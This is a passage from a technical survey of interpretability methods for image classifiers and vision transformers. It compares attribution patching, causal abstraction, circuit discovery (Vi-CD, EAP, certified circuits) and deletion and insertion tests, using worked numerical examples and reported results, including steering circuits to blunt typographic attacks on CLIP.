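For example, suppose the logit depends on the wheel unit as M(a) = 4a − a², and the unit's value is 1 for the first picture and 3 for the second. The slope at 1 is 2 and δ is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 4. But M(1) and M(3) are both 3, so patching does not change the logit. The curvature term, ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, accounts for the entire error.

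With a zero baseline, δ is −a, and the estimate is minus the gradient times the activation. Gradient times activation, one of the oldest attribution scores, therefore estimates how much removing the unit would lower the logit.

If only one unit moves along the path and everything else stays fixed, integrated gradients give the effect of patching that unit, M(a + δ) − M(a), and the only error comes from using a finite number of steps. But the usual method moves all the inputs together, so each score is a share of their joint effect. This is why the edges in Kim and colleagues' concept graphs can differ from the effects of removal. Their insertion and removal tests are interventions, but they check the ranking of the concepts, not the size of each edge.

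Researchers accept the approximation because it takes less computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains that exact patching needs a separate intervention for each component, while a single backward pass estimates all of the effects. For the 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet50, exact patching needs 2,048 patched runs for each pair of pictures instead of one backward pass.

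In language models, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from nonlinearities in the layers after the patched component, not from the component itself. They propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate, and the score in the example above is exactly 1. Adding the curvature term to the estimate takes one more backward pass.

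The gap between estimated and measured effects varies between models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak correlation between the two in a language model (R² = 0.27), and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation in one model that controls a robot from images and text.

### One function and four correct answers

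Even exact measurements can give different answers, because they answer different questions. Suppose that a car detector receives input from the wheel unit, a, and a windscreen unit, b, and computes

$$f = \min(1, a + b)$$

In a photograph of a car, both units are fully active, so a = b = 1 and f = min(1, a + b) = 1. The sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either unit has no effect and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero sets both units to α and raises α from 0 to 1, so the output is min(1, 2α). Each unit's gradient is 1 in the first half of this path and 0 in the second, so each unit gets an attribution of 0.5. Removing one unit leaves the output at min(1, 1) = 1, and removing both lowers it to 0.

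| Measurement | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for each unit | Would a slight change in this unit change the output? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 0.5 for each unit | What share of the change from baseline to picture does this unit get? |
| Removing one unit | No change | Does the output need this unit while the other is present? |
| Removing both units | Falls by 1 | Does the output need at least one of them? |

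All four results are correct, but none describes the mechanism, which is "add the two activations and cap the sum at 1". That description yields every number in the table and also covers cases the table leaves out. For example, it implies that in a picture with a wheel but no windscreen, removing the wheel unit would lower the output by 1.

The example also shows why a single ablation can mislead. A researcher who silenced only the wheel unit, and only in photographs of complete cars, would conclude that it had no causal role. The curvature correction wouldn't help either, because the function is flat around a = b = 1 and so its second derivatives are also zero. Attention in transformers can cause a similar problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which attribution patching missed effects because the attention had saturated, meaning its weights barely responded to small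 changes.

The four results together don't identify the function. The function g = a + b − ab also equals 1 at a = b = 1, where its gradients, 1 − b and 1 − a, are zero. Integrated gradients again give 0.5 to each unit, removing one changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 1. Setting both units to 0.5 distinguishes the two functions, because f is still 1 while g is 0.75. A researcher who claims that the detector caps a sum should predict this result before running the experiment.

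### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. Behavioural faithfulness means the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means the explanation's internal steps also match the model's. They define this match by comparing the explanation's intermediate values with the model's activations at each layer, over a stated set of inputs. The match can be partial, so explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree.

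A network could compute the capped sum in at least two ways. One network has a hidden unit h = ReLU(1 − a − b), which measures how far the evidence falls short of 1, and outputs 1 − h. Another has two hidden units, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and outputs the first minus the second. The two networks always agree because a and b are activations after a ReLU and so are never negative. The explanation "measure the shortfall and subtract it from 1" is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to the one with h. It predicts that silencing a single hidden unit will produce an output of 1 for every picture, even a blank one. This is true of the network with h, but in the other network, silencing the unit that computes the excess over 1 raises the output for the car photograph to 2.

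In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation based only on inputs and outputs describes what a model does but not how it does it, and may be the same for components that work differently. They require an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct each component it covers, within a chosen margin of error.

They also point out that comparing explanations layer by layer has a weakness, because an architecture's layers aren't necessarily the natural steps of its computation. A computation may spread over several layers, or several layers may amount to a single step. Matching activations on ordinary pictures can also mislead. If the two-unit network contained an extra copy of h with no outgoing weights, the copy's activations would match the shortfall explanation perfectly, although nothing would use them. Gauderis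 and colleagues therefore distinguish agreement on naturally occurring data from agreement under interventions, and only agreement under interventions makes an explanation causally faithful.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this requirement into a procedure. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each from the others. The explanation is a simple algorithm with a few variables. Researchers pair each variable with a group of neurons and run the same experiment on both models.

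The experiment is an interchange intervention, which runs the model on a base input but sets one internal variable to the value it would take for a different, source input. In the network, this is called activation patching. The algorithm gets the matching change, and its output should agree with the network's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The researchers built a small network by hand in which four neurons represent the result of the first check and four others represent the result of the second.

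Suppose the base input is triangle–triangle and triangle–square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Suppose the source input is square–triangle and triangle–triangle, in which the first pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, giving the four neurons for the first check their values from the source should make the network answer "true", as if neither pair matched, and it does. The predictions also held for every other combination of the 81 possible inputs, including those in which the two groups of neurons took their values from different sources.

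Trained networks rarely match an algorithm so completely. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes the usual measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing and, as Geiger and colleagues note, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs, which is behavioural faithfulness.

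A wrong explanation can still have high accuracy. The car detector fires if there is a wheel or a windscreen, but someone might propose that only the windscreen matters. To test this, researchers copy the wheel unit's value from one picture (the source) into another (the base). The proposal predicts the wrong output only when the source has a wheel and the base has no windscreen. If wheels and windscreens each occur independently in half of the pictures, the proposal is 75% accurate. If windscreens instead occur in nine pictures in ten, it is 95% accurate, although it gives the wheel unit no role. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the interventions on which competing explanations disagree.

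Researchers also don't need to choose the groups of neurons in advance. Inspecting the weights of a network that had learned the shapes task from examples didn't reveal whether it followed the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work that found a rotation of the activations under which the network did follow it. The variables in a causal abstraction can therefore be directions in activation space as well as neurons.

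### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science worked out a similar standard for biology. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon being explained. A list of important parts would not meet this standard.

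Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this account to neural networks, drawing on the work of Carl Craver and William Bechtel. They describe three activities: decomposition, which breaks a capacity into simpler functions; localisation, which assigns each function to a part of the system; and recomposition, which rebuilds the system from those parts.

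The main example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues followed the connections from these neurons back to the pixels and found a circuit that spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Neurons that respond to simple edge patterns feed others that respond to rough lines, which feed detectors of lines and early curves, and these combine into curve detectors. The researchers used artificial images that varied the fill and colour of the curves to rule out the possibility that the neurons responded to a limited set of curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and its neurons responded to the same images in much the same way as the originals.

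Kästner and Crook regard the reconstruction as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. It is strong evidence that the described steps are enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the original network uses only those steps, because a rebuilt circuit can match the original's responses without including everything that contributes to them. The account also covers only curve detection, so it doesn't explain how the network recognises a car.

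Kästner and Crook give another example in which CLIP classifies an apple as a phone because someone has stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. A heatmap may correctly highlight the label without explaining why the word outweighs the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, and Kästner and Crook argue that knowing about these neurons makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. Their explanation is plausible. Patching the neurons' values from a run on the labelled apple into a run on an unlabelled one would test whether they carry the label's influence to the output.

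Kästner and Crook also distinguish "holistic" explanations, which capture a model's entire functional structure, from "global" ones. A plot of how one feature affects the output on average counts as global because it describes the whole model, but it doesn't show the model's structure. A global account can therefore be correct and useful without being mechanistic.

### Reading the network's own attention

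Some researchers argue that an explanation comes closer to the mechanism if it is taken directly from the operations the network uses. Attention is the obvious candidate, because a transformer's attention weights determine how information moves between patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) proposes the native-readout hypothesis, which holds that an explanation's faithfulness, as measured by changing the input, is limited by its structural distance from the model's decision mechanism.

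The researchers trained four networks to classify defects on semiconductor wafer maps. For a small vision transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which averages each layer's attention weights, accounts for the part of each token that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. They used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and for Swin, a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid. To test the explanations, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and averaged the class probability over the process, so a lower score is better.

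Over three training runs, Attention Rollout scored 0.211 and the Grad-CAM pairings scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the same vision transformer, the score rose to 0.492, about the same as removing pixels at random. Because the network stayed the same, this is good evidence that the explanation method caused the difference. Using only the last layer's attention gave 0.367, so combining the layers helped too. The vision transformer was the least accurate classifier, but the ranking was the same on images that all four networks classified correctly.

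The advantage depended on how pixels were removed and on the dataset. The table gives results for a single training run of each network. MVTec AD is a set of photographs of manufactured goods, with and without defects.

| Network and explanation | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
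| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Jia and colleagues suggest that setting pixels to zero favours the small, sharp regions that Attention Rollout highlights. The MVTec AD comparison is less controlled because it uses pretrained networks and only one run of each.

RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records how the class probability changes, without using the network's internals. On the wafer maps it scored between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks, better than any method that used their internals. Jia and colleagues conclude that using a model's internal operations helps to match explanations with architectures but doesn't guarantee the best explanation.

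The result also limits what the test can show about mechanisms. If a method with no access to the network's internals gets the best score, a good score can't show that an explanation is close to the mechanism, only that the pixels it highlights affect the output. Attention Rollout uses quantities from the real computation, which is an advantage over an explanation made up afterwards. But it combines only the attention weights, and leaves out what each token contains and what the later layers do with it. It also gives the same map whichever class the user asks about, so it can't explain why the network predicted one defect rather than another.

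### When outputs are enough

Another view is that many global questions can be answered without knowing the mechanism. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on watermarks can add and remove them in a large and varied set of pictures, much as GIFT does with other features, and the answer doesn't depend on how the network is wired. If two networks give the same output for every possible picture, a user who only sees those outputs has no practical reason to prefer one wiring to the other. Kästner and Crook accept that methods such as LIME can be adequate for particular tasks, like helping people judge which of two classifiers is better.

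They object that a rule that holds in one set of images may fail in another, and there are far too many possible images to test them all. Suppose researchers edit the wheels out of thousands of photographs of cars, all with windscreens, and the car detector's output never changes. They conclude that wheels don't matter. But when they edit the wheels out of a photograph of a go-kart, which has no windscreen, the output changes.

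Input-output testing would have exposed the dependence if the researchers had removed the windscreens as well. But they would have had to think of that combination, and 20 features that can each be present or absent already give more than a million combinations. If they knew that the network adds wheels and windscreens and caps the sum, they would know which combination to try.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. Well-chosen edits may be enough to decide whether to use a classifier on a known kind of picture. But an engineer who wants to remove the classifier's reliance on watermarks by changing a few weights, without retraining it, must know which units carry the watermark's influence and what else those units do.

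## What do interventions on vision models show that attribution misses?

Researchers have worked out what individual units do, and how later layers use them, for only a few parts of any image classifier. The best documented are the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Chris Olah, one of the researchers involved, compared the task to reading a program whose variables have lost their meaning, with lines such as "is_curve = ???". Olah (2020) says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a researcher has to understand the neurons correctly before understanding the weights that connect them.

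### Rebuilding the curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* examines ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer. Each neuron responds most to curves of one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Much of the work concerned neuron 379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Many of the pictures that activate it most show clocks, but attribution helped to rule out a clock detector by tracing the activation to the curves in the pictures. These attributions are exact because the neuron is linear in the layer below before the ReLU is applied.

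Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy pictures, which leaves some doubt.

Drawings gave better evidence because the researchers could control exactly what each one contained. Some simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The researchers also tested the rival explanation that the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation. Angles did activate it, but rounder corners activated it more strongly.

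The network builds each of these detectors by giving positive weights to simpler line and curve detectors that lie along the curve's tangent. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this description to set the weights of the handmade network mentioned earlier.

Kästner and Crook see this reconstruction as a severe test. An attribution graph can't be tested this way, because a ranking of connections doesn't give enough detail to build a network. The handmade detectors tolerate changes in colour and texture less well than the originals, so the original network must do something that the description omits.

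The curve circuit contains only a small fraction of InceptionV1's several million parameters, yet the researchers spent months on the curve family after expecting to need a week. It was also an unusually convenient circuit to study, because its ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another and explaining one explains much about the others. Neurons in the next layer are already harder to name. Neuron 406 looked like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

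### Finding circuits automatically

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of this manual work with an algorithm. The algorithm scores the link between each pair of neurons in successive layers by multiplying the size of the earlier neuron's activation by a gradient and averaging over example pictures. It then keeps the few neurons in each layer with the strongest links to the others it has kept. With 100 pictures of cars and five neurons per layer, it recovered all four neurons, including wheel and window detectors, of a car circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

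The algorithm is itself an attribution method, but Rajaram and colleagues used it only to propose circuits, which they then tested by removal. They retrained InceptionV1 on composite images of two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer. When they disabled the sports car circuit and gave the network this pair, it still recognized the loafer but not the car, and was about equally likely to predict any of the classes that include a loafer.

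They also removed equally large groups of neurons chosen in other ways. Removing random neurons or those with the largest weights had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing the most active neurons had a clear effect, but a smaller one than removing the proposed circuit, and the two groups had few neurons in common. Some neurons are therefore strongly active for a concept but contribute little to the output, and activation maps would highlight them.

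In one test, CLIP had to name the colour of traffic lights in photographs with the opposite colour written on them. It was right only 3% of the time. Disabling a text-detecting circuit that contained 6% of the connections in one layer raised its accuracy to 87%.

Some graphs are called circuits although their edges are only scores. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) scores a connection between two channels by multiplying the absolute size of its weights by the strength of the earlier channel's activation, so a connection that suppresses the later channel can get the same score as one that excites it. Removing the connection would show which effect it has.

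### Vi-CD: testing the connections of a vision transformer

A circuit made of neurons shows which neurons matter, but not which connections between them do. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for the connections that matter in vision transformers, using Vi-CD, a method that adapts a procedure for language models.

The nodes of the graph are attention heads and MLP blocks, which are small networks that process each token separately. An edge between two nodes is what the earlier node adds to the residual stream, which the later node reads. To limit the number of edges, the researchers treat all attention heads in a layer as sharing one input. A ViT-B, a standard transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, then has about 2,000 edges.

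To find the edges that carry evidence for "zebra", Vi-CD needs a version of each picture without the zebra. A segmentation model outlines the animal, and an inpainting model fills the gap with plausible background. The method then mixes the network's activations for the two pictures. For a proposed circuit C, node v receives the input

$$\mathrm{in}_v^{C} = \sum_u \big(i_e\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_e)\, r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

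Here r_u(x) is what node u adds for the original picture, and r_u(x̃) is what it adds for the inpainted one. The indicator i_e is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose v receives 4, 1 and 2 from nodes A, B and C for the original picture, and 0, 1 and 1 for the inpainted one. Its total input is 7 with the zebra and 2 without. If the circuit contains only the edge from A, B and C keep their inpainted values and the input is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so this edge alone restores 4 of the 5 units of difference.

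Vi-CD starts with all the edges and visits them one at a time, switching each to its inpainted value. If the logit for "zebra" changes by less than a set threshold, the edge stays switched for the rest of the search. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified pictures per class and chose each class's threshold so that the circuit would keep more than 80% of the original performance. They evaluated the final circuits by accuracy rather than by the logit used in the search.

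### Comparison with EAP and EAP-IG

The researchers compared Vi-CD with two attribution methods from work on language models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from a gradient, using the slope approximation described earlier. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. Both methods used the same graph as Vi-CD, and the researchers used random pruning as a lower bound.

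On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or at most about 200. EAP performed close to random pruning at every circuit size. EAP-IG did better but needed many more edges than Vi-CD, and using ten steps instead of three made little difference. On OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the attribution methods also had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the edges.

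Żukowska and colleagues claim that their Vi-CD circuits are "up to 10x sparser" than those of earlier methods, based on a comparison with EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy. The paper plots this comparison but has no table of accuracy at each circuit size that readers could use to check the factor. The factor also can't apply at every size, because a Vi-CD circuit with 9% of the edges is ten times smaller only if the EAP-IG circuit has 90%. The results section mentions every ImageNet class, while the appendix lists thresholds for 20. The curves and the researchers' description support a large advantage for Vi-CD, but the exact factor is uncertain.

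The capped car detector from earlier suggests one reason for the advantage. In a photograph with both a wheel and a windscreen, the slope at that input would be zero for both edges, and EAP-IG would score them equally, so any cutoff would keep both or neither. Vi-CD would switch off the wheel edge and leave it off because the output would not change. Switching off the windscreen edge would then lower the output by 1, so Vi-CD would keep that edge, which is enough to preserve the full output.

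Repeated intervention can show that one part has become essential after another was removed, which scores from the intact network do not show. But the smaller circuit is a less complete description because it leaves out the wheel, which the network would need in a photograph without a windscreen. If Vi-CD had processed the edges in the opposite order, it would have kept the wheel and removed the windscreen.

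The circuits themselves also vary. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits per class from different samples of pictures. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges found in at least one of the two. The overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share 75 to 89 edges. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the network and suggest thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but the overlap also grew steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128 pictures, so some of the variation is probably sampling noise.

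The circuits do reflect similarities between classes. The circuits for two corgi breeds share many more edges with each other than either shares with the circuit for "revolver", which is closest to the circuits for other weapons.

### What inpainting leaves out

In the example with nodes A, B and C, B contributes 1 whether or not the zebra is there. Switching B's edge changes nothing, so Vi-CD always removes that edge. The same applies to any evidence that inpainting leaves in the picture.

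Hohman and colleagues found that most training photographs of the tench, one of the classes with a Vi-CD circuit, show someone holding the fish. If inpainting removes only the fish, the hands remain in both the original and the inpainted image, so the circuit can't include the edges that carry evidence from the hands, however much a classifier relies on them.

Żukowska and colleagues present this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. This focus is reasonable for studying how a network recognises a fish, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding shortcuts in the background. It also changes what the accuracy figures mean. The edges outside the circuit still carry information about the background, so a circuit with fewer than 10% of the edges restores the evidence from the object but may not be able to classify the picture without the other edges.

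The choice of replacement also affects other circuit methods. Rajaram and colleagues set activations to zero, which removes evidence from both the object and the background.

### Steering against typographic attacks

A typographic attack places a misleading word in a picture, like the "phone" label on the apple described earlier. To find the edges responsible for the attack's effect, Żukowska and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by keeping activations from the picture with the word and taking replacements from the same picture without it. They did this for 13 words that worked well as attacks on OpenCLIP.

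For each component in the circuit, they rescaled its outputs to equal length and averaged the difference between pictures with and without text. This gave a direction v. They then removed that direction from the component's output h at each image patch:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The number c measures how much of v the output contains, and α sets the strength of the correction. The ReLU leaves outputs unchanged if they point away from v. (The paper's formula also has a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.) The table shows average results before and after steering, in per cent:

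| Position of the text | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers report that steering reduced attack success by more than 90%, but they chose the strength α to achieve a 90% reduction. The drop in accuracy on pictures without text is more informative. It was a little over one percentage point in the first two settings and seven points in the setting with text along the border.

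Comparisons with other edges support the claim that the circuit matters. Steering an equal number of random edges reduced attack success much less than steering the circuit's edges. Steering only edges outside the circuit barely reduced it and sometimes increased it.

A second benchmark, RoCOCO, gave a less clear result. It inserts words such as weapon names into captions and measures how often a model matches these captions to harmless pictures. The rate was 11.7% without steering, about 5% when the researchers steered circuits for weapons, and about 9% when they steered random edges. Steering random edges therefore produced about 40% of the improvement that steering the weapon circuits did.

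Successful steering shows that the text's influence passes through the steered components and that changing their outputs can block most of it. This is causal evidence, which no heatmap provides. Żukowska and colleagues go further and conclude that their circuits capture "genuine mechanisms", but steering does not show what each component computes. Subtracting the average effect of text would weaken the attack whether a component recognises letters, responds to the texture of print or passes on the meaning of a word.

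The result is also weaker evidence about individual edges than about components. The paper describes the intervention as limited to the circuit's edges, but its formula changes a component's output, which may also reach nodes along edges outside the circuit. An experiment could test a single edge by changing only what one later node receives from the component.

### Guaranteeing that a circuit is stable

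If replacing a few example pictures changes a circuit, the circuit may describe the examples more than the network. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with randomised smoothing, a technique originally used to show that small changes to an input can't alter a classifier's answer. Here the input is the set of example pictures, and the answer is whether a component belongs to the circuit.

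The method can be added to any circuit-finding algorithm. It makes 1,000 random subsets of the example images, deleting each image with probability 0.6, and runs the algorithm on every subset. It certifies a neuron as "in" if the neuron appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, and as "out" if it is absent from more than 95%. It leaves the remaining neurons uncertified and excludes them from the final circuit.

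Suppose a neuron appears in 95% of the circuits and someone swaps one example for another. In 60% of the subsets the swapped picture is missing anyway, so the swap changes nothing. At worst, the neuron disappears from all the others, which lowers its share by 40 percentage points to 55%. It still has a majority. In general, with a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of edits that the guarantee covers is

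$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is about 1.17, so the default guarantee for image classifiers covers a single insertion, deletion or substitution. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits with larger sets of examples. At the same threshold, covering 59 edits would require deleting about 99% of the pictures each time. The procedure estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

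The theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after the edit. This calculation guarantees something slightly weaker, that a neuron can't switch from "in" to "out". If a new picture always caused the algorithm to drop a neuron, the neuron's share could fall from 100% to 60%, and a rerun with the 95% rule would then not classify it as either.

Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes and tested each one on pictures of its own class by setting all the other channels to zero. The table gives results for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. Each accuracy is the highest across circuit sizes, and the size is the share of channels in that circuit:

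| Test pictures | Full network, accuracy | Ordinary circuit, accuracy (size) | Certified circuit, accuracy (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (0.70) | 0.95 (0.34) |
| ImageNet-C, degraded pictures | 0.57 | 0.72 (0.70) | 0.92 (0.42) |
| OOD-CV, unfamiliar conditions | 0.20 | 0.73 (0.40) | 0.93 (0.27) |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 0.07 | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.34) |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate in every row. The largest reduction in this table is 52%; the paper's headline figure of up to 80% fewer components comes from a language model. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes components that respond to misleading cues. In the circuit for "digital watch", the certified neurons respond to watch faces, and many of the neurons without a verdict respond to hands and wrists.

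These accuracies don't show that the circuits reproduce the network's behaviour. On ImageNet-A, the network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the pictures. The test also uses only pictures of the circuit's own class, so a digital-watch circuit that labelled every picture "digital watch" would score 100%.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* suggests another reason why a circuit might outperform the full network. It hypothesizes that a network needs inhibition to settle conflicts between the pathways of different categories. Isolating one category's circuit would remove many of these conflicts, whether or not the deleted channels responded to misleading cues.

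If the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, removing the neurons for wrists may produce a better watch detector but a less faithful account of the network. A guarantee of stability doesn't show whether the account is faithful, because it concerns only whether the same components would be selected again.

### From locating components to naming them

Most of these circuits cover one class at a time, so a full account of an ImageNet classifier would need a thousand of them and some way to combine them. Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes, and the combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, trace circuits for individual concepts in a picture rather than for whole classes. One of their examples merges 20 such circuits for a single picture in ResNet50.

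Neither kind of circuit shows what its components compute. Vi-CD might find that an attention head in layer 5 sends important information to the MLP block in layer 8, but not whether that information is about stripes, legs or the outline of an animal. A list of 200 edges, even if every edge has passed a causal test, doesn't give enough detail for someone to build the components, as the description of the curve detectors did. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking next for the neurons within each edge that carry the most interpretable information.

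In January 2026, *CFM* (2026) introduced a system that names what a vision model represents. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken announced it in November, and idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes it as an explanatory layer for models that connect images with language. A small network translates the model's numerical values for each image patch into concepts with short written labels, and the system shows which regions of the image its results are based on. Its developers include Jonas Fischer and Bernt Schiele, who worked on both Vi-CD and Certified Circuits, but the system doesn't search for circuits. Its labels could help researchers propose what a Vi-CD edge carries, but they would still have to change the labelled concept and check that the later component responds as predicted.

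## What do insertion and deletion tests establish?

Researchers test a circuit by removing its components, or by removing everything else. They test an attribution similarly. In a deletion test, they remove parts of the image in order of their attribution scores and record how quickly the output falls. In an insertion test, they add the parts to an empty image in the same order and record how quickly the output rises. Deletion and insertion tests supply much of the evidence for heatmaps and the main evidence for the edges in Kim and colleagues' concept graphs.

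### Scoring a ranking of pixels

According to Gevaert and colleagues, Samek and colleagues introduced deletion in 2015. *RISE* (2018) added insertion. Each test's score is the area under its curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion if the ranking is faithful.

For example, a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "junco". The head contributes 0.4 of this, the body 0.3, the branch 0.1 and the sky nothing. The remaining 0.1 is the probability for an empty picture. Each step covers a quarter of the picture, so the area under the curve is a quarter of the sum of the average heights between neighbouring points. For the first row below, that is ¼ × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325.

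| Test and order | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: head, body, branch, sky | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion: body, head, branch, sky | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Deletion: average of all orders | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Insertion: head, body, branch, sky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

The area under the curve depends only on how the scores rank the pixels, so an explanation that gives the head 100 points and the body 3 gets the same 0.325 as one with the correct contributions. The Sensitivity-n metric also uses the sizes of the scores. It removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in output, but this correlation is the same if every score is twice as large as it should be.

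In this example the deletion and insertion areas for the same order always add up to 1, so one test is enough. When features interact, one test is no longer enough. The car detector described earlier adds the evidence from a wheel and a windscreen and caps the sum at 1, so either part alone gives the full output. An explanation that ranks the wheel first and the windscreen last, behind the road and the sky, has an insertion area of 0.875, the best possible. Its deletion area is also 0.875, far worse than the 0.375 of an order that removes the wheel and the windscreen first. For a detector that needs both parts, the same ranking does well on deletion, and only insertion reveals the mistake.

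### Removing a concept

Fel and colleagues adapted the tests to concepts. Their C-Deletion test sets the amounts of the concepts in an activation to zero, one after another, and runs the rest of the network on what remains. C-Insertion starts with every amount at zero and restores them one after another.

Setting a concept's amount to zero doesn't always remove the concept. Take the overlapping vectors from earlier, "bird chest" (1, 0) and "bird belly" (0.8, 0.6), and an activation with one unit of each, (1.8, 0.6). Setting the amount of "bird chest" to zero leaves (0.8, 0.6), which still has a component of 0.8 along the chest direction. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) instead gradually removes the part of the feature maps that lies along the concept's direction, which here would leave (0, 0.6). Removing the direction tests whether the network uses anything that lies along it, whereas setting the amount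 to zero tests a node in a concept graph.

Concept deletion can also favour a bad dictionary. If the reconstruction loses everything the classifier needs, the output starts near zero and stays there, which gives a nearly perfect deletion area. Kim and colleagues (2024) noticed that dictionaries with better insertion scores tended to have worse deletion scores, so they compared dictionaries by insertion area minus deletion area. On this measure, their k-means dictionary did best in most layers of ResNet50. The sparse autoencoder did better in the later layers, but the researchers found its concepts more ambiguous, so a high score doesn't guarantee concepts that people can understand.

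The score also depends on the reference value. *CHARTER* (2026), a computational pathology study, compares the prediction from a small set of evidence with the prediction from all the evidence, and also with the prediction from the candidates each method had selected beforehand. The choice of reference can also matter with dictionaries. Suppose the network's output is 0.9, one dictionary's reconstruction gives 0.9 and another's gives 0.3, and five concepts from either dictionary give 0.3. Those five concepts recover a third of the first reconstruction's output and all of the second's, but only a third of the network's output in both cases. Kim and colleagues' interlayer curves start from the reconstruction, so they can't show what it has already lost.

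### Pictures the network never met

A photograph with black squares is unlike anything in the training set. If the probability of "junco" falls when the squares cover the bird's head, the cause may be the missing head or the unfamiliar squares.

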